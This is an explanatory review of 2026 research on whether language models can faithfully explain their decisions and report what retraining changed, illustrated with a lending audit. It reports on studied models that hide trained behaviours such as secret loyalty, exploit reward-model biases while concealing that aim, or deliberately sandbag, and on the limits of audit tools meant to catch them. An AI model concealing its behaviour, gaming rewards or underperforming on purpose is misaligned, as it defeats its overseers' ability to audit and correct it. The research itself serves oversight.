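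In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) had four models submit data to a program that rejected every attempt for a new reason. With each action, the model rated how unpleasant its state was, from 1 to 7. In some runs, the models had a tool that supposedly cleared "processing strain" but did nothing for the task. After using it, they lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points, although no run succeeded. In other runs, the same models had a tool with a neutral description instead, which had a smaller effect.

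In further runs, Szeider told the models to ignore the tool's wording and base their ratings only on the task's progress. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 still lowered their ratings after using the tool. Szeider notes that the ratings may have been false, or the wording may have changed something inside the models, much as a placebo can reduce a patient's pain.

These were ratings of a state, not reasons for a decision, so the result doesn't contradict Mayne and colleagues. But if two versions of a model report different things about themselves, and the instructions around the model have also changed, the new wording alone may have caused the difference.

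### Training a model to explain its earlier behaviour

Developers can train a model to give better explanations, but the training may also change how the model behaves. If it does, the explanations in the training data describe the model's old behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether a model trained this way describes its old behaviour or its new one.

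They mainly used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Before training, even with examples to follow, it explained only 14 to 18 per cent of cases correctly. The researchers ran it on each question with and without a cue, and wrote the correct explanation from the two answers, such as "the response would change to B". They then trained it on these explanations while penalising changes in its behaviour. For each pair of training examples, the quantity to minimise was:

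loss = −log p(e | q) + λ × KL(p₀ ‖ p)

In the first term, which concerns explanations, *p*(*e* | *q*) is the probability the model gives to the correct explanation *e* when asked question *q*. If that probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the term falls from 0.69 to 0.11.

The second term, a KL divergence, measures how far the model's behaviour has changed by comparing its probabilities for its ordinary answers, *p*, with the original model's, *p*₀. The divergence is zero if the probabilities are unchanged. If the original model gave A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, and the trained model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, it is about 0.09. The weight λ, which was 1 in the main experiments, determines how strongly training discourages such changes.

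The model's behaviour still drifted during training on the hint questions. It kept both of its original answers, with and without the hint, in about 86 per cent of cases. The researchers therefore worked out a second set of correct explanations from the trained model's answers. In some cases, the old and new behaviour required different explanations, so the researchers could tell which behaviour the model was describing.

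| Task | Cue | What the cue may change | Explanation matched current behaviour where the two differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | A hint naming one option | The option chosen | 79% |
| Personal disputes from Reddit | An instruction framing the story as the user's own or someone else's | Whether the model blames the user | 82% |
| Harmless and harmful requests | A description of the user's role | Whether the model refuses | 63% |

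In some cases, a hint switched the original model's answer from, say, B to A, but the trained model answers B with or without the hint. The training data taught the trained model that its answer would change without the hint, but in most of these cases it correctly says that its answer would stay the same, even though nobody had given it an explanation of its new behaviour. The result for refusals is much weaker, not far above an even split. That task was also harder, because the model wrote free text and another model had to judge whether it had refused.

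The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the behaviour term. The model then kept both original answers in only about 54 per cent of training cases, and its explanations fitted the original model's behaviour better than its own. Blandfort and Pawar saw something similar when they trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. The training changed that behaviour, and the models partly described how they had behaved before.

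Guo and colleagues also checked whether the new behaviour was simply easier to explain. They trained a copy of the original model to explain the trained model. On the exam questions, the copy was right 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 88 per cent for the trained model explaining itself. Four other models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, also explained their current behaviour better than their original behaviour on this task.

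### Inside the model

If the explanations depend on the current behaviour, the same internal calculations should influence both. To test this, Guo and colleagues chose pairs of exam questions with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the model's answer to one question but not the other. While the model processed one question, they replaced some of its *activations*, the intermediate numbers it calculates, with those from the other question. They did this at one layer and one position in the text at a time, and measured how much each replacement changed the answer and the explanation.

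Replacements that strongly affected the answer also tended to affect the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.527 in the model trained without the behaviour term and 0.20 in the original model. This is good evidence that training connected the explanation to the process that produces the answer.

However, the connection is incomplete. A correct explanation also depends on what the model would answer without the hint. The researchers repeated the test with that answer and found a correlation when they copied activations in one direction but not in the other. They could not explain the difference.

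### When the effect disappears

Even a weak behaviour term produced the effect, but the effect vanished when λ was below about 0.005 or when the training explanations contained too many errors. In one experiment, the researchers kept rewriting the explanations during training so that a chosen share of them fitted the model's current behaviour. When that share was 70 per cent or more, the model explained itself better than it explained the original. At 60 per cent or less, it explained neither well.

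This threshold does not always apply. Guo and colleagues also trained Qwen on explanations of a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, which agreed with Qwen's in only 53 per cent of cases. Qwen still described its own behaviour better than Llama's, although its accuracy fell from 88 to 69 per cent. The threshold appeared in an experiment with a higher *learning rate* (how much each training step changes the model). At the usual rate, random errors did little harm.

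The effect was absent at the lowest learning rate tested and grew at higher rates, even though the model then drifted further from the behaviour it was learning to explain. This contradicts the researchers' theory that the training explanations must stay close to the model's current behaviour, and they acknowledge that their account is incomplete.

Many developers save computing power by training only a small set of added weights, called a *low-rank adapter*. The effect appeared only with adapters of rank 96 or higher (rank measures an adapter's size). A developer could therefore follow the same procedure with a smaller adapter and get a model whose explanations describe its predecessor's behaviour. The training also fails if the cue hardly ever matters. A model that refuses nearly every harmful request, whatever the user's role, will learn to answer that changing the role would make no difference.

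Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* that developers can't calculate the correct labels once and reuse them, because which explanations are faithful depends on the model's current decisions. But Guo and colleagues' results show that old labels can be good enough, at least for questions about a named cue.

Cheah and colleagues gave models a harder task, which was to mention an influential factor without being asked about it. In their example, a model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Adding the word "secretly" might change its answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", and a faithful explanation would then mention that word. Models first trained to predict which insertions would change their decisions became fairly good at it, with correlations above 0.66, but still failed to mention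 those insertions in their explanations. The explanations improved only when the researchers rewarded the models for mentioning factors that had mattered and leaving out those that had not. An auditor should therefore ask about specific cues, since a model may leave out a factor that it could have identified if asked.

### When other training changes the behaviour

Developers change models for many reasons unrelated to explanations. Guo and colleagues tested whether a model's explanations would follow such changes by adding training data that contained no explanations. They first taught the model answers to nonsense questions about invented sciences, which it could not already have known. The model then correctly explained the effect of a hint for 90.5 per cent of these questions and 79.8 per cent of new nonsense questions. A model trained on the same explanations but not on the nonsense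 predicted this model's behaviour no better than chance.

They then used four more realistic additions to the training: ordinary chatbot conversations, unusually warm replies, general web text and blunt refusals of harmful requests. Earlier research had shown that training on warm replies makes models more inclined to agree with users. Each addition changed the model's behaviour, and its explanations always fitted its new behaviour better than its original behaviour. The model also explained its new behaviour better than a model without the additional training could. A developer could therefore use such explanations to look for side effects of an update without writing new explanations for each update.

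After the training, one of the two models the researchers checked for general ability scored about 5 percentage points lower on school maths and almost 7 points lower on a test of truthfulness. They trained and tested each model on only one kind of cue, so nobody knows whether a model trained on hints could explain the effect of, say, an applicant's address.

The evidence is mixed on whether language models can accurately describe changes in their own behaviour without special training in explanation. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that models described themselves as more harmful after harmful training, and as less harmful after further training corrected them. But *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes a model that learned to avoid five ingredients. Training raised its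 compliance from 4 to 90 per cent, while its score for listing the forbidden ingredients fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5.

### Two faithful explanations of one changed decision

Even if a model always explained its present behaviour correctly, those explanations would not on their own explain how it differs from its predecessor. Suppose a lender uses a language model to assess loan applications. Last year's version approved an applicant whose file mentions a gap in employment, and this year's version refuses her. An auditor asks each version what it would decide without the gap. The table shows two ways the new version might behave.

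| | Decision with the gap | Decision without it | Faithful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | Approve | Approve | Removing the gap would change nothing |
| New version, first possibility | Refuse | Approve | Removing the gap would lead to approval |
| New version, second possibility | Refuse | Refuse | Removing the gap would change nothing |

In the first case, the new version's explanation shows that the employment gap matters now, but the auditor must also ask the old version to learn that it didn't matter before. Even then, the auditor doesn't know what caused the change. The lender may have retrained the model on defaults by people with employment gaps or added a sentence to the prompt, or the provider may have replaced the model. In the second case, both versions give the same correct explanation although their decisions differ, so the auditor has to ask about other cues.

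The new version can't replace the old one as a source of explanations, because the more closely its explanations follow its current behaviour, the less they reveal about how the old version behaved. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) prompts models to compare themselves with the model they came from, whereas Guo and colleagues did not ask their models for such a comparison.

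An auditor also can't add the explanation training afterwards, because the training can change the model's answers. On new exam questions, Guo and colleagues' trained model matched the original model's answers both with and without the hint in only about 80 per cent of cases. If a lender trained last year's model to explain itself now, the auditor would be questioning a somewhat different model from the one that approved the applicant. The lender would have to do this training on each version before putting it into use.

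If both versions of the model are still available, the auditor can delete the gap from the file and run both versions on the edited file, which answers the question more reliably than asking the models. Self-explanations are more useful for choosing what to delete, because a file may contain hundreds of details and an explanation can suggest which ones to test first.

### The sceptics and their critics

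Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) doubt that a model's explanations of its own answers can be faithful at all. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, they argue that a model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how that process worked. They also criticise tests that remove cues, because a model's answer to the same prompt can vary between runs, and deleting even a comma can change it. A model may also answer from general knowledge when the relevant passage is gone.

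A tester can reduce the first two problems by running each prompt several times and by also deleting passages that should not matter. Randomness does not seem to be the main reason explanations fail. Mayne and colleagues calculated that random variation limited the possible gain for one model, Qwen3-32B, to 78 per cent, but its explanations achieved only 36 per cent. The third problem is less serious for the test. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves point out that if the answer stays the same without a passage the model called decisive, the explanation was wrong.

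Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for genuine introspection. A model's report must depend on internal information that nobody could work out from the input alone, and the model must represent its own internal states as such, rather than just being influenced by them. They re-examined two kinds of experiment that seemed to show introspection. In one, models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' activations, but simple classifiers given only the input predicted them equally well. In the other, models detected when researchers had tampered with their activations, but Singh and colleagues found that four open-weight models often reported tampering when only the prompt was unusual.

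Guo and colleagues' results come closer to meeting the first condition, since the trained model explained itself better than a copy trained to explain it. They don't establish the second, and the researchers don't claim that their models are aware of their own processes. An auditor needs a model to be right about what would change its decisions, which doesn't require self-awareness. But an auditor who doesn't know how the model produces its explanations has little reason to trust them on untested kinds of cases.

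In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) answer the sceptics by proposing to train models for consistency between what they do and how they describe it. *Introspective Coupling* has four authors, all of whom also co-wrote *Position*. Ordinary training scores each response separately, so a model can give a sensible answer and a sensible explanation that contradict each other. Pres and colleagues would score the two together, for example with 0 if they agree and −1 if they do not. Developers would also keep the ordinary training goals, because otherwise a model could become consistent trivially.

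Training can make a model's description of its behaviour match that behaviour by changing either one. Suppose a lender's model uses postcodes, contrary to its own description of how it decides. Training could correct the description or stop the model from using postcodes. Pres and colleagues see value in both, but the second changes the model's decisions, so the lender would have another change to explain.

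This proposal responds well to the complaint that untrained explanations are unreliable, but it does not show that trained ones will stay faithful when there is a reason to mislead. Guo and colleagues say it is not yet known whether faithfulness survives if models learn to deceive. A lender could also train its model on explanations that leave out an embarrassing factor. An auditor would therefore have to choose some of the cues independently, remove them and compare the results with the model's predictions.

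## Whether a retrained language model can report what retraining changed

Guo and colleagues' models could explain how a named cue affected an answer, but an auditor of a retrained model often doesn't know which cue to name. Suppose a lender fine-tunes its language model on last year's defaults, and the new version rejects far more applicants. The auditor would like to ask the new version an open question about what it does differently, and learn that it now counts gaps in employment against applicants.

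Fine-tuning only changes a model's weights and leaves no written record inside it, so an accurate report of what changed has to come from the weight changes themselves. Several groups of researchers have therefore tried to train models to describe changes in their own weights.

### One add-on for thousands of fine-tunes

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, proposed a method called *Diff Interpretation Tuning*. It has four steps:

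1. Choose an original model and a long list of possible changes, such as a fondness for a particular topic.
2. For each change, have a language model write conversations that show it, and fine-tune a separate copy of the original on them.
3. Train a single add-on, a low-rank adapter, to work with all these copies. The program attaches it to one copy after another, asks what topic the copy was trained on, and adjusts the add-on to make the right answer more probable.
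4. Attach the finished add-on to a new fine-tune and ask the same question.

Only the add-on changes in the third step. The weights that produce an answer are always:

original weights + fine-tuning change + add-on

The original weights, the add-on and the question are the same for every fine-tune. If two fine-tunes consistently output different topics, the difference must come from how fine-tuning changed each model.

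To test the method, Goel and colleagues made 4,760 fine-tunes, each with its own topic and a secret trigger. The trigger was an opening line containing a code that began with three particular digits. For example, one fine-tune compared language models to star basketball players when the code had the right digits and otherwise responded normally. The researchers trained the add-on on 4,660 fine-tunes and tested it on the other 100. Another language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for its similarity to the true topic.

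For Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the add-on scored 4.76, compared with 1.21 for asking the fine-tunes directly and 1.38 for having another model guess the topic from their answers to 20 ordinary questions. When the 20 questions included the trigger, guessing worked about as well as the add-on, so the add-on's advantage is that an auditor doesn't need to know the trigger. The add-on also scored 4.66 on fine-tunes with a different kind of trigger, an invisible character at the start of the question.

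In a second test, each fine-tune had learned to write 100 invented news stories based on one headline that it never saw. A new add-on trained on 8,760 of these fine-tunes reconstructed the headlines of 100 others with a score of 4.22. Neither add-on worked well on the other's task. The add-on for topics scored 1.25 on the news fine-tunes, and the add-on for news scored 1.22 on the topics, hardly better than direct questions did. A lender could not expect either to describe a change in how its model assesses loans.

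The method also failed to recover the triggers. When Goel and colleagues trained add-ons to report the three digits instead of the topic, the add-ons got none of the 100 test cases right on any of five models. They suspect that this task is harder in principle, since it can be easy to see what a program may print but very hard to find the input that makes it do so. For loans, this failure matters more than the success with topics, because the auditor can already see the refusals and wants to know what in an applicant's file triggers them.

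### Larger models and a wider range of behaviours

In *Introspection Adapters* (April 2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues tried to make the method work on unfamiliar kinds of behaviour. They moved to Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, and made 682 fine-tunes of eight kinds. One downplayed fire risks, and another added mistakes only when a user asked it to fix spelling. Their main add-on used six of the eight kinds.

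They consider the larger model the most important improvement. In a separate experiment with smaller models, the share of correct answers about new behaviours of familiar kinds rose from 37.7 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3 per cent at 14 billion. Training on more kinds of behaviour helped less with unfamiliar kinds. At 14 billion parameters, the share of correct answers on unfamiliar models rose from 1.9 per cent with one kind in training to 10.0 per cent with five, then levelled off.

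Shenoy and colleagues also added a second training stage to discourage invented reports. They set aside a tenth of the fine-tunes, had the add-on describe them, and had a language model score each description from 1 to 10. They then paired descriptions that scored at least 7 with ones that scored at least 2 points lower, and used *direct preference optimisation* to train the add-on to prefer the better one. For the model that downplays fire risks, the add-on would learn to prefer a description that mentions fire safety over "I try to be helpful", which could be true of any chatbot. The second stage raised the share of correct reports on both familiar and unfamiliar models.

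### The AuditBench test

The main test used 56 models that other researchers had built to compare audit methods. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each model one of 14 worrying behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They taught the behaviour with either conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained each model not to admit the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. They built one model for each combination of behaviour, teaching method and concealment method.

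A language model acts as the investigator. It questions one of the 56 models, with or without an extra tool, then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The run counts as a success if any guess is right. Shenoy and colleagues report success in 59 per cent of runs with their add-on, 53 per cent with the next-best tool, and 44 per cent with the best tool that reads a model's internal calculations.

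The add-on's lead may be smaller than this suggests. The current version of *AuditBench* reports 58.0 per cent for a tool that doesn't need the weights. In this tool, a helper model writes the openings of many texts, and the model under investigation continues them outside the usual chat format. The add-on's figure differs by one percentage point, which means little because the two figures come from separate papers.

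The text tool succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs on models that had learned from documents, and these runs account for much of its overall success. It helped much less with models that had learned from demonstrations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger concealment training. A lender would usually train on past decisions, which are demonstrations, so the tool's average probably overstates how well it would work for a lender.

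The scoring is also more lenient than an auditor would want. A list can count as successful even if it contains nine wrong guesses. When Shenoy and colleagues graded individual answers, they accepted any that named the right general type of behaviour. For example, a model that deliberately does badly only in number theory gets credit for reporting that it does badly in maths. An auditor of loans would need more detail, such as whether the model penalises every gap in employment or only recent ones.

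### Answers without an investigator

In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) measured how often the AuditBench models' own answers identified the hidden behaviour without an investigator interpreting them. They used the 14-billion-parameter versions and an add-on trained on 520 fine-tunes. The add-on soon began to memorise those fine-tunes, because after 300 training steps it had been trained on each one about 18 times.

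Their remedy is to create extra training examples by averaging the weights of two fine-tunes:

merged model = λ × first fine-tune + (1 − λ) × second fine-tune

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1. If one fine-tune flatters users and the other inserts false quotations, a merged model tends to do some of both, and the add-on learns to report both. When merged models made up three quarters of the training examples, the rate of correct answers rose by 4.7 percentage points. Boëlle and colleagues describe this as a relative improvement of 31 per cent, which implies a rise from about 15 to 20 per cent, with about four in five answers still failing to name the behaviour.

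They also found that the original method's accuracy falls when the fine-tune under examination had a different learning rate, more rounds of training or a larger adapter than the fine-tunes used to train the add-on. Averaging reduces this problem. In a test based on 987 ordinary language tasks, such as translation from Gujarati to Marathi, it raised the score in one setting from 3.95 to 4.24 out of 5. However, the description of every task in the test had also appeared in training, so the add-on had to recognise a familiar task in new weights, which is easier than describing a new one.

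### Sixteen behaviours without the aim that united them

Most of these experiments gave each model a single behaviour to report. Shenoy and colleagues also tested a model with 52 distinct behaviours. It was a copy of one that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of *reward models*, the programs that score responses during training. All 52 behaviours served the aim of getting higher scores, and the model had been trained further to hide that aim.

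Shenoy and colleagues asked this model 100 general questions. Without the add-on, it reported two of the 52 behaviours. With the add-on, it reported 16, although the add-on had learned to report only one behaviour per model. But none of its answers stated that it was trying to score well with reward models.

The model had not been trained on one of the 16 behaviours, but had generalised to it from the others. An auditor who treated the 16 reports as a full account might ask the developer to remove those behaviours one by one. That would leave 36 others in place, and the model could also generalise to new ones.

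The experiment doesn't show why the add-on never reported the aim. Its training examples described habits but never a purpose behind several habits, so it may not have learned to report one. The model's training to conceal the aim may have worked. Or the model may have had no single internal representation of the aim, which may have existed mainly in the minds of the people who designed the training. Researchers could test the first explanation by training an add-on using models whose behaviours share a known purpose.

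The same gap could matter in lending. Suppose a lender rewards its model for fee income instead of repayment. The model might report that it now favours larger loans and people who have paid late fees before. The auditor could confirm both reports by replaying old files. The lender could still defend each preference separately, for example by arguing that large loans cost less to administer. To learn that both came from the reward for fees, the auditor would have to examine how the lender trained the model.

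### Reports of changes that never happened

A model that has not changed should report no change, but Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that their add-on often fails this test. When a model lacks the behaviours the add-on was trained to report, the add-on tends to report them anyway, most of all on the original model, which the researchers had not fine-tuned.

They also tested the add-on with two models that other researchers had trained to *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform. It reported some kind of sandbagging in 33.0 per cent of answers, compared with 15.8 per cent for models that had other faults but did not sandbag. Suppose an auditor takes one answer from each of 100 models, ten of which sandbag. At these rates, the add-on would correctly report sandbagging in about three of the ten and falsely report it in about 14 of the other 90, so fewer than one report in five would be right.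 Asking each model many questions would make the difference in rates easier to see, but two sandbagging models are too few to establish the normal rates.

The details of these claims were often wrong too. Many answers described a model that failed on certain questions unless the user gave a password, because the sandbagging models in the add-on's training had worked that way. The mix of training examples also affects how readily an add-on reports faults. When Shenoy and colleagues included fine-tunes with harmless roles, such as a safety-minded medical expert, the average rate of correct reports on AuditBench models with bad behaviour fell from 40.5 to 25.6 per cent.

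A report may accurately describe a retrained model's behaviour even though the behaviour predates the retraining. In another experiment, Shenoy and colleagues started from a model that already had a hidden behaviour and trained an add-on on its fine-tunes. The add-on reported the old behaviour in 8 to 10 per cent of answers. When the same behaviours were introduced after the add-on's training, it reported them in 22 to 26 per cent. The add-on therefore reports new behaviour more often than old, but doesn't reliably distinguish between them. The auditor also has to check the old version, as with explanations of single decisions.

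Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) address false reports more directly in *Imprint Reader*. They criticise the earlier methods for readily producing made-up descriptions of updates that contain no information. The question in the first experiments encourages such descriptions, because asking a model what topic it was trained on implies that there was one. Chen and colleagues instead ask general questions that don't hint at what may have changed.

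The researchers trained a complete copy of the original model as a reader that describes what fine-tuning changed. To examine a fine-tuned model, they added its weight changes to the reader's weights and asked for a description. A quarter of the training examples were controls, in which the weight change was either zero or random noise and the right answer was that nothing meaningful had changed. In the rest, fine-tuning had taught the model either a new fact or a new behaviour. For facts, the researchers kept only fine-tuned models that could answer a question the original model could not, so a wrong report could not be due to failed fine-tuning.

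The reader rarely identified real changes under these conditions. When Chen and colleagues had it describe each new fine-tune 100 times, at least one description was right for only 2 per cent of the facts and 16 per cent of the behaviours. An auditor, who wouldn't know the right answer, might have to check all 100 descriptions and would usually find that none was correct. The much higher scores in Goel and colleagues' tests seem to depend on a narrow task and a question that reveals what kind of answer to give.

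### Changes that nobody chose

In all of these studies, researchers chose a behaviour and trained a model to show it. A lender's problem is more likely to be a side effect of training. For example, a model trained to predict defaults might also become harsher towards people with foreign degrees. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, from August 2026, is closer to this situation. It covers 213 public fine-tunes of two open-weight models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B. People had made these fine-tunes for many purposes, including programming, translation and medical questions.

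The researchers sent 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories to the original models and to every fine-tune. A language model scored each response from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance. The change in a category is:

change = average score of the fine-tune − average score of the original

If a fine-tune's average for fraud rises from 1.4 to 1.9, the researchers label that +0.5 change "slightly riskier". They treat changes smaller than 0.08 as no change and those of 0.60 or more as substantial. On average, the fine-tunes became riskier in many categories and safer on copyright, but individual fine-tunes varied widely.

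The researchers then trained add-ons to report these changes. An ordinary add-on receives the same input as the layer it is attached to. Their new version separately receives the output of the original weights and the amount that fine-tuning adds to it, so it can use the difference directly. In the hardest test, which used new fine-tunes and new categories, the add-ons had to report whether the model had become safer, riskier or neither.

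| Method | Qwen3-14B, correct | Gemma 3 12B, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common answer | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Fine-tune without an add-on | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| Classifier that reads the model's internal state | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Ordinary add-on | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| New add-on | 56.3% | 51.9% |

In a test of only 12 fine-tunes of Qwen and nine of Gemma, the new add-on beat the fixed answer by eight percentage points on one model and by less than one on the other. On categories that had appeared in training, the new add-on beat the fixed answer by seven or eight points on both models. The fine-tunes without an add-on did worse than random guessing, perhaps partly because an answer counted as wrong unless it contained exactly one of the prescribed labels.

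In a second task, the models wrote reports of 200 to 300 words on how their behaviour had changed. Both add-ons improved these reports in every comparison, and the new one improved them more. A classifier can't produce such a report, so this result is the better argument for the method. But the reports could not explain causes. The reference reports used for training came from another language model, which compared the two versions' responses and was told not to speculate about training data, objectives or causes.

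The researchers had to run the same requests on both versions of the model to get the correct answers, and an auditor who has both versions can do the same. Self-reports would save work if a company had hundreds of fine-tunes and wanted to know which to test first, but an add-on that barely beats giving the same answer every time would not help much with that choice.

### Comparing the answers of two versions

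The other approach compares the two versions from outside, without relying on the models' self-reports. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested a method that needs only the models' answers. They sent both models the same 1,000 prompts, taken from real chatbot conversations. For each prompt, a language model listed the differences between the two answers. A program grouped similar differences, and a language model summarised each group as a hypothesis, for instance that one version uses more tables.

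They then checked each hypothesis on 500 new prompts, using two measures:

frequency = prompts where the difference appears / all prompts

accuracy = prompts where it appears in the predicted direction / prompts where it appears

One of the models had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice, and the method found that it gave harmful advice. This difference appeared on 17 of the 500 prompts (a frequency of 3.4 per cent), and the harmful model was the predicted one every time (an accuracy of 100 per cent). An average over all the prompts could easily have hidden such a rare change.

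Kempf and colleagues also compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found undocumented differences. The newer preview used more tables and mathematical notation, while the stable release was more conversational. A direct count confirmed the difference in tables, which appeared in 13.9 per cent of the preview's answers and 0.7 per cent of the stable release's. Anyone can repeat this count, so it protects an auditor against false reports much better than a model's self-report can.

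The method can still miss a change completely. For another model, which had been fine-tuned to assume that its user was a woman, the method reported shorter and less detailed answers, which were real side effects, but not the assumption about gender. Few of the 1,000 prompts were likely to reveal that assumption. A rival method that looks for patterns in a separate model's internal features also missed it. Kempf and colleagues conclude that such methods are not yet tested well enough to serve as a safety audit on their own.

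An auditor of a lending model would use loan files as prompts, including pairs that differ in only one detail. If the model gives reasons, grouping the differences between the old and new versions' answers might show that the new version mentions employment gaps more often. If it returns only "approve" or "refuse", there is no wording to compare, and the auditor would do better to compare approval rates directly, as in the credit scoring examples.

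### Comparing what happens inside

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares two models' activations, the values they compute internally. Researchers try to break activations down into *features*, directions in the space of possible activations that often correspond to a recognisable concept. A *crosscoder* learns one dictionary of features for both models, with a separate direction in each model for every feature. It is trained to reconstruct both models' activations from a small number of these features.

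A feature that matters only to the first model should have a long direction there and a very short one in the second. The usual measure is:

share of first model = length in first / (length in first + length in second)

With lengths of 3 and 1, the share is 0.75. A share near 1 suggests that the feature is exclusive to the first model. But training favours features that help reconstruct both models, so ordinary crosscoders tend to miss exclusive ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserve part of the dictionary for each model and fix the other model's length at zero in that part. In tests on artificial data, this method found more of the exclusive concepts but also produced more false alarms.

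The researchers found a feature connected with the Chinese Communist Party's positions in the Chinese model Qwen3-8B, and one for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama 3.1. They also found an unexpected feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals over copyright. They confirmed what these features do by strengthening or weakening them. When they strengthened the copyright feature, the model cited copyright in refusing to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they weakened it, the model stopped refusing but mostly made up the text users had asked for.

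Such a test gives stronger evidence about causes than any of the self-reports, because it changes one internal factor and observes the result. It identifies the mechanism that currently produces a behaviour, but Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claims about where their features come from. An auditor would therefore not learn whether a company had trained the behaviour deliberately or the data had produced it by accident.

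Most of the features their method flagged as exclusive matched no meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend the method only as a first screening. The results also depend partly on chance, since when they repeated the training with different random starting points, the Communist Party feature appeared in all three runs and the American one in two. They suggest that the method could have flagged GPT-4o's flattery before release, but they did not test this. In preliminary experiments, they had trouble isolating features when one model was a fine-tune of the other, which is the comparison the lender's auditor needs.

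### Access to the models, and trials on real decisions

Which of these methods an auditor could use depends first on what the organisation can hand over.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What a correct result names |
|---|---|---|
| Add-ons for self-reports | The new version's weights, and hundreds or thousands of labelled fine-tunes of the same original | A behaviour, not necessarily new |
| Imprint Reader | The weight changes, and thousands of labelled fine-tunes | A new fact or behaviour |
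| Grouping differences in answers | Answers from both versions to the same prompts | A difference in behaviour and how often it appears |
| Crosscoders | The internal activations of both versions | A feature present in only one version |

Without the provider's help, a lender that rents access to a model can only compare answers. The provider could run an add-on itself and publish the results, but an add-on works only on fine-tunes of the model it was trained for, so it would not work on a replacement built from scratch. Crosscoders can compare models with different designs, so they would still work if the provider had kept the old model.

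None of the methods shows who decided on a change or why. Goel and colleagues' news test comes closest to identifying a cause, because the add-on reconstructs a headline that summarises the training data. If something similar worked for lending, a model might report that it had learned from defaults among people who had lost their jobs, and the auditor would know which data to ask for.

None of these papers tests its method on a system that decides about loans, benefits, jobs or medical treatment. The public fine-tunes in the August study include some made for medicine and law, but the researchers examined only how they respond to harmful requests. The closest are 98 fine-tunes in Shenoy and colleagues' training set, each of which had learned a crude rule for making choices, such as always buying the cheapest home. Here too, the researchers had picked the rule themselves and trained the model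 on little else.

A lender could run a more realistic trial at modest cost by fine-tuning one copy of its model on ordinary loan data and another on the same data plus examples that penalise employment gaps of more than six months. An investigator who did not know which version was which would examine both, along with an unchanged copy of the original, and then check every reported rule by editing loan files and rerunning them. The unchanged copy is essential because a method that reports a new rule there would also lead to accusations against lenders that had changed nothing.
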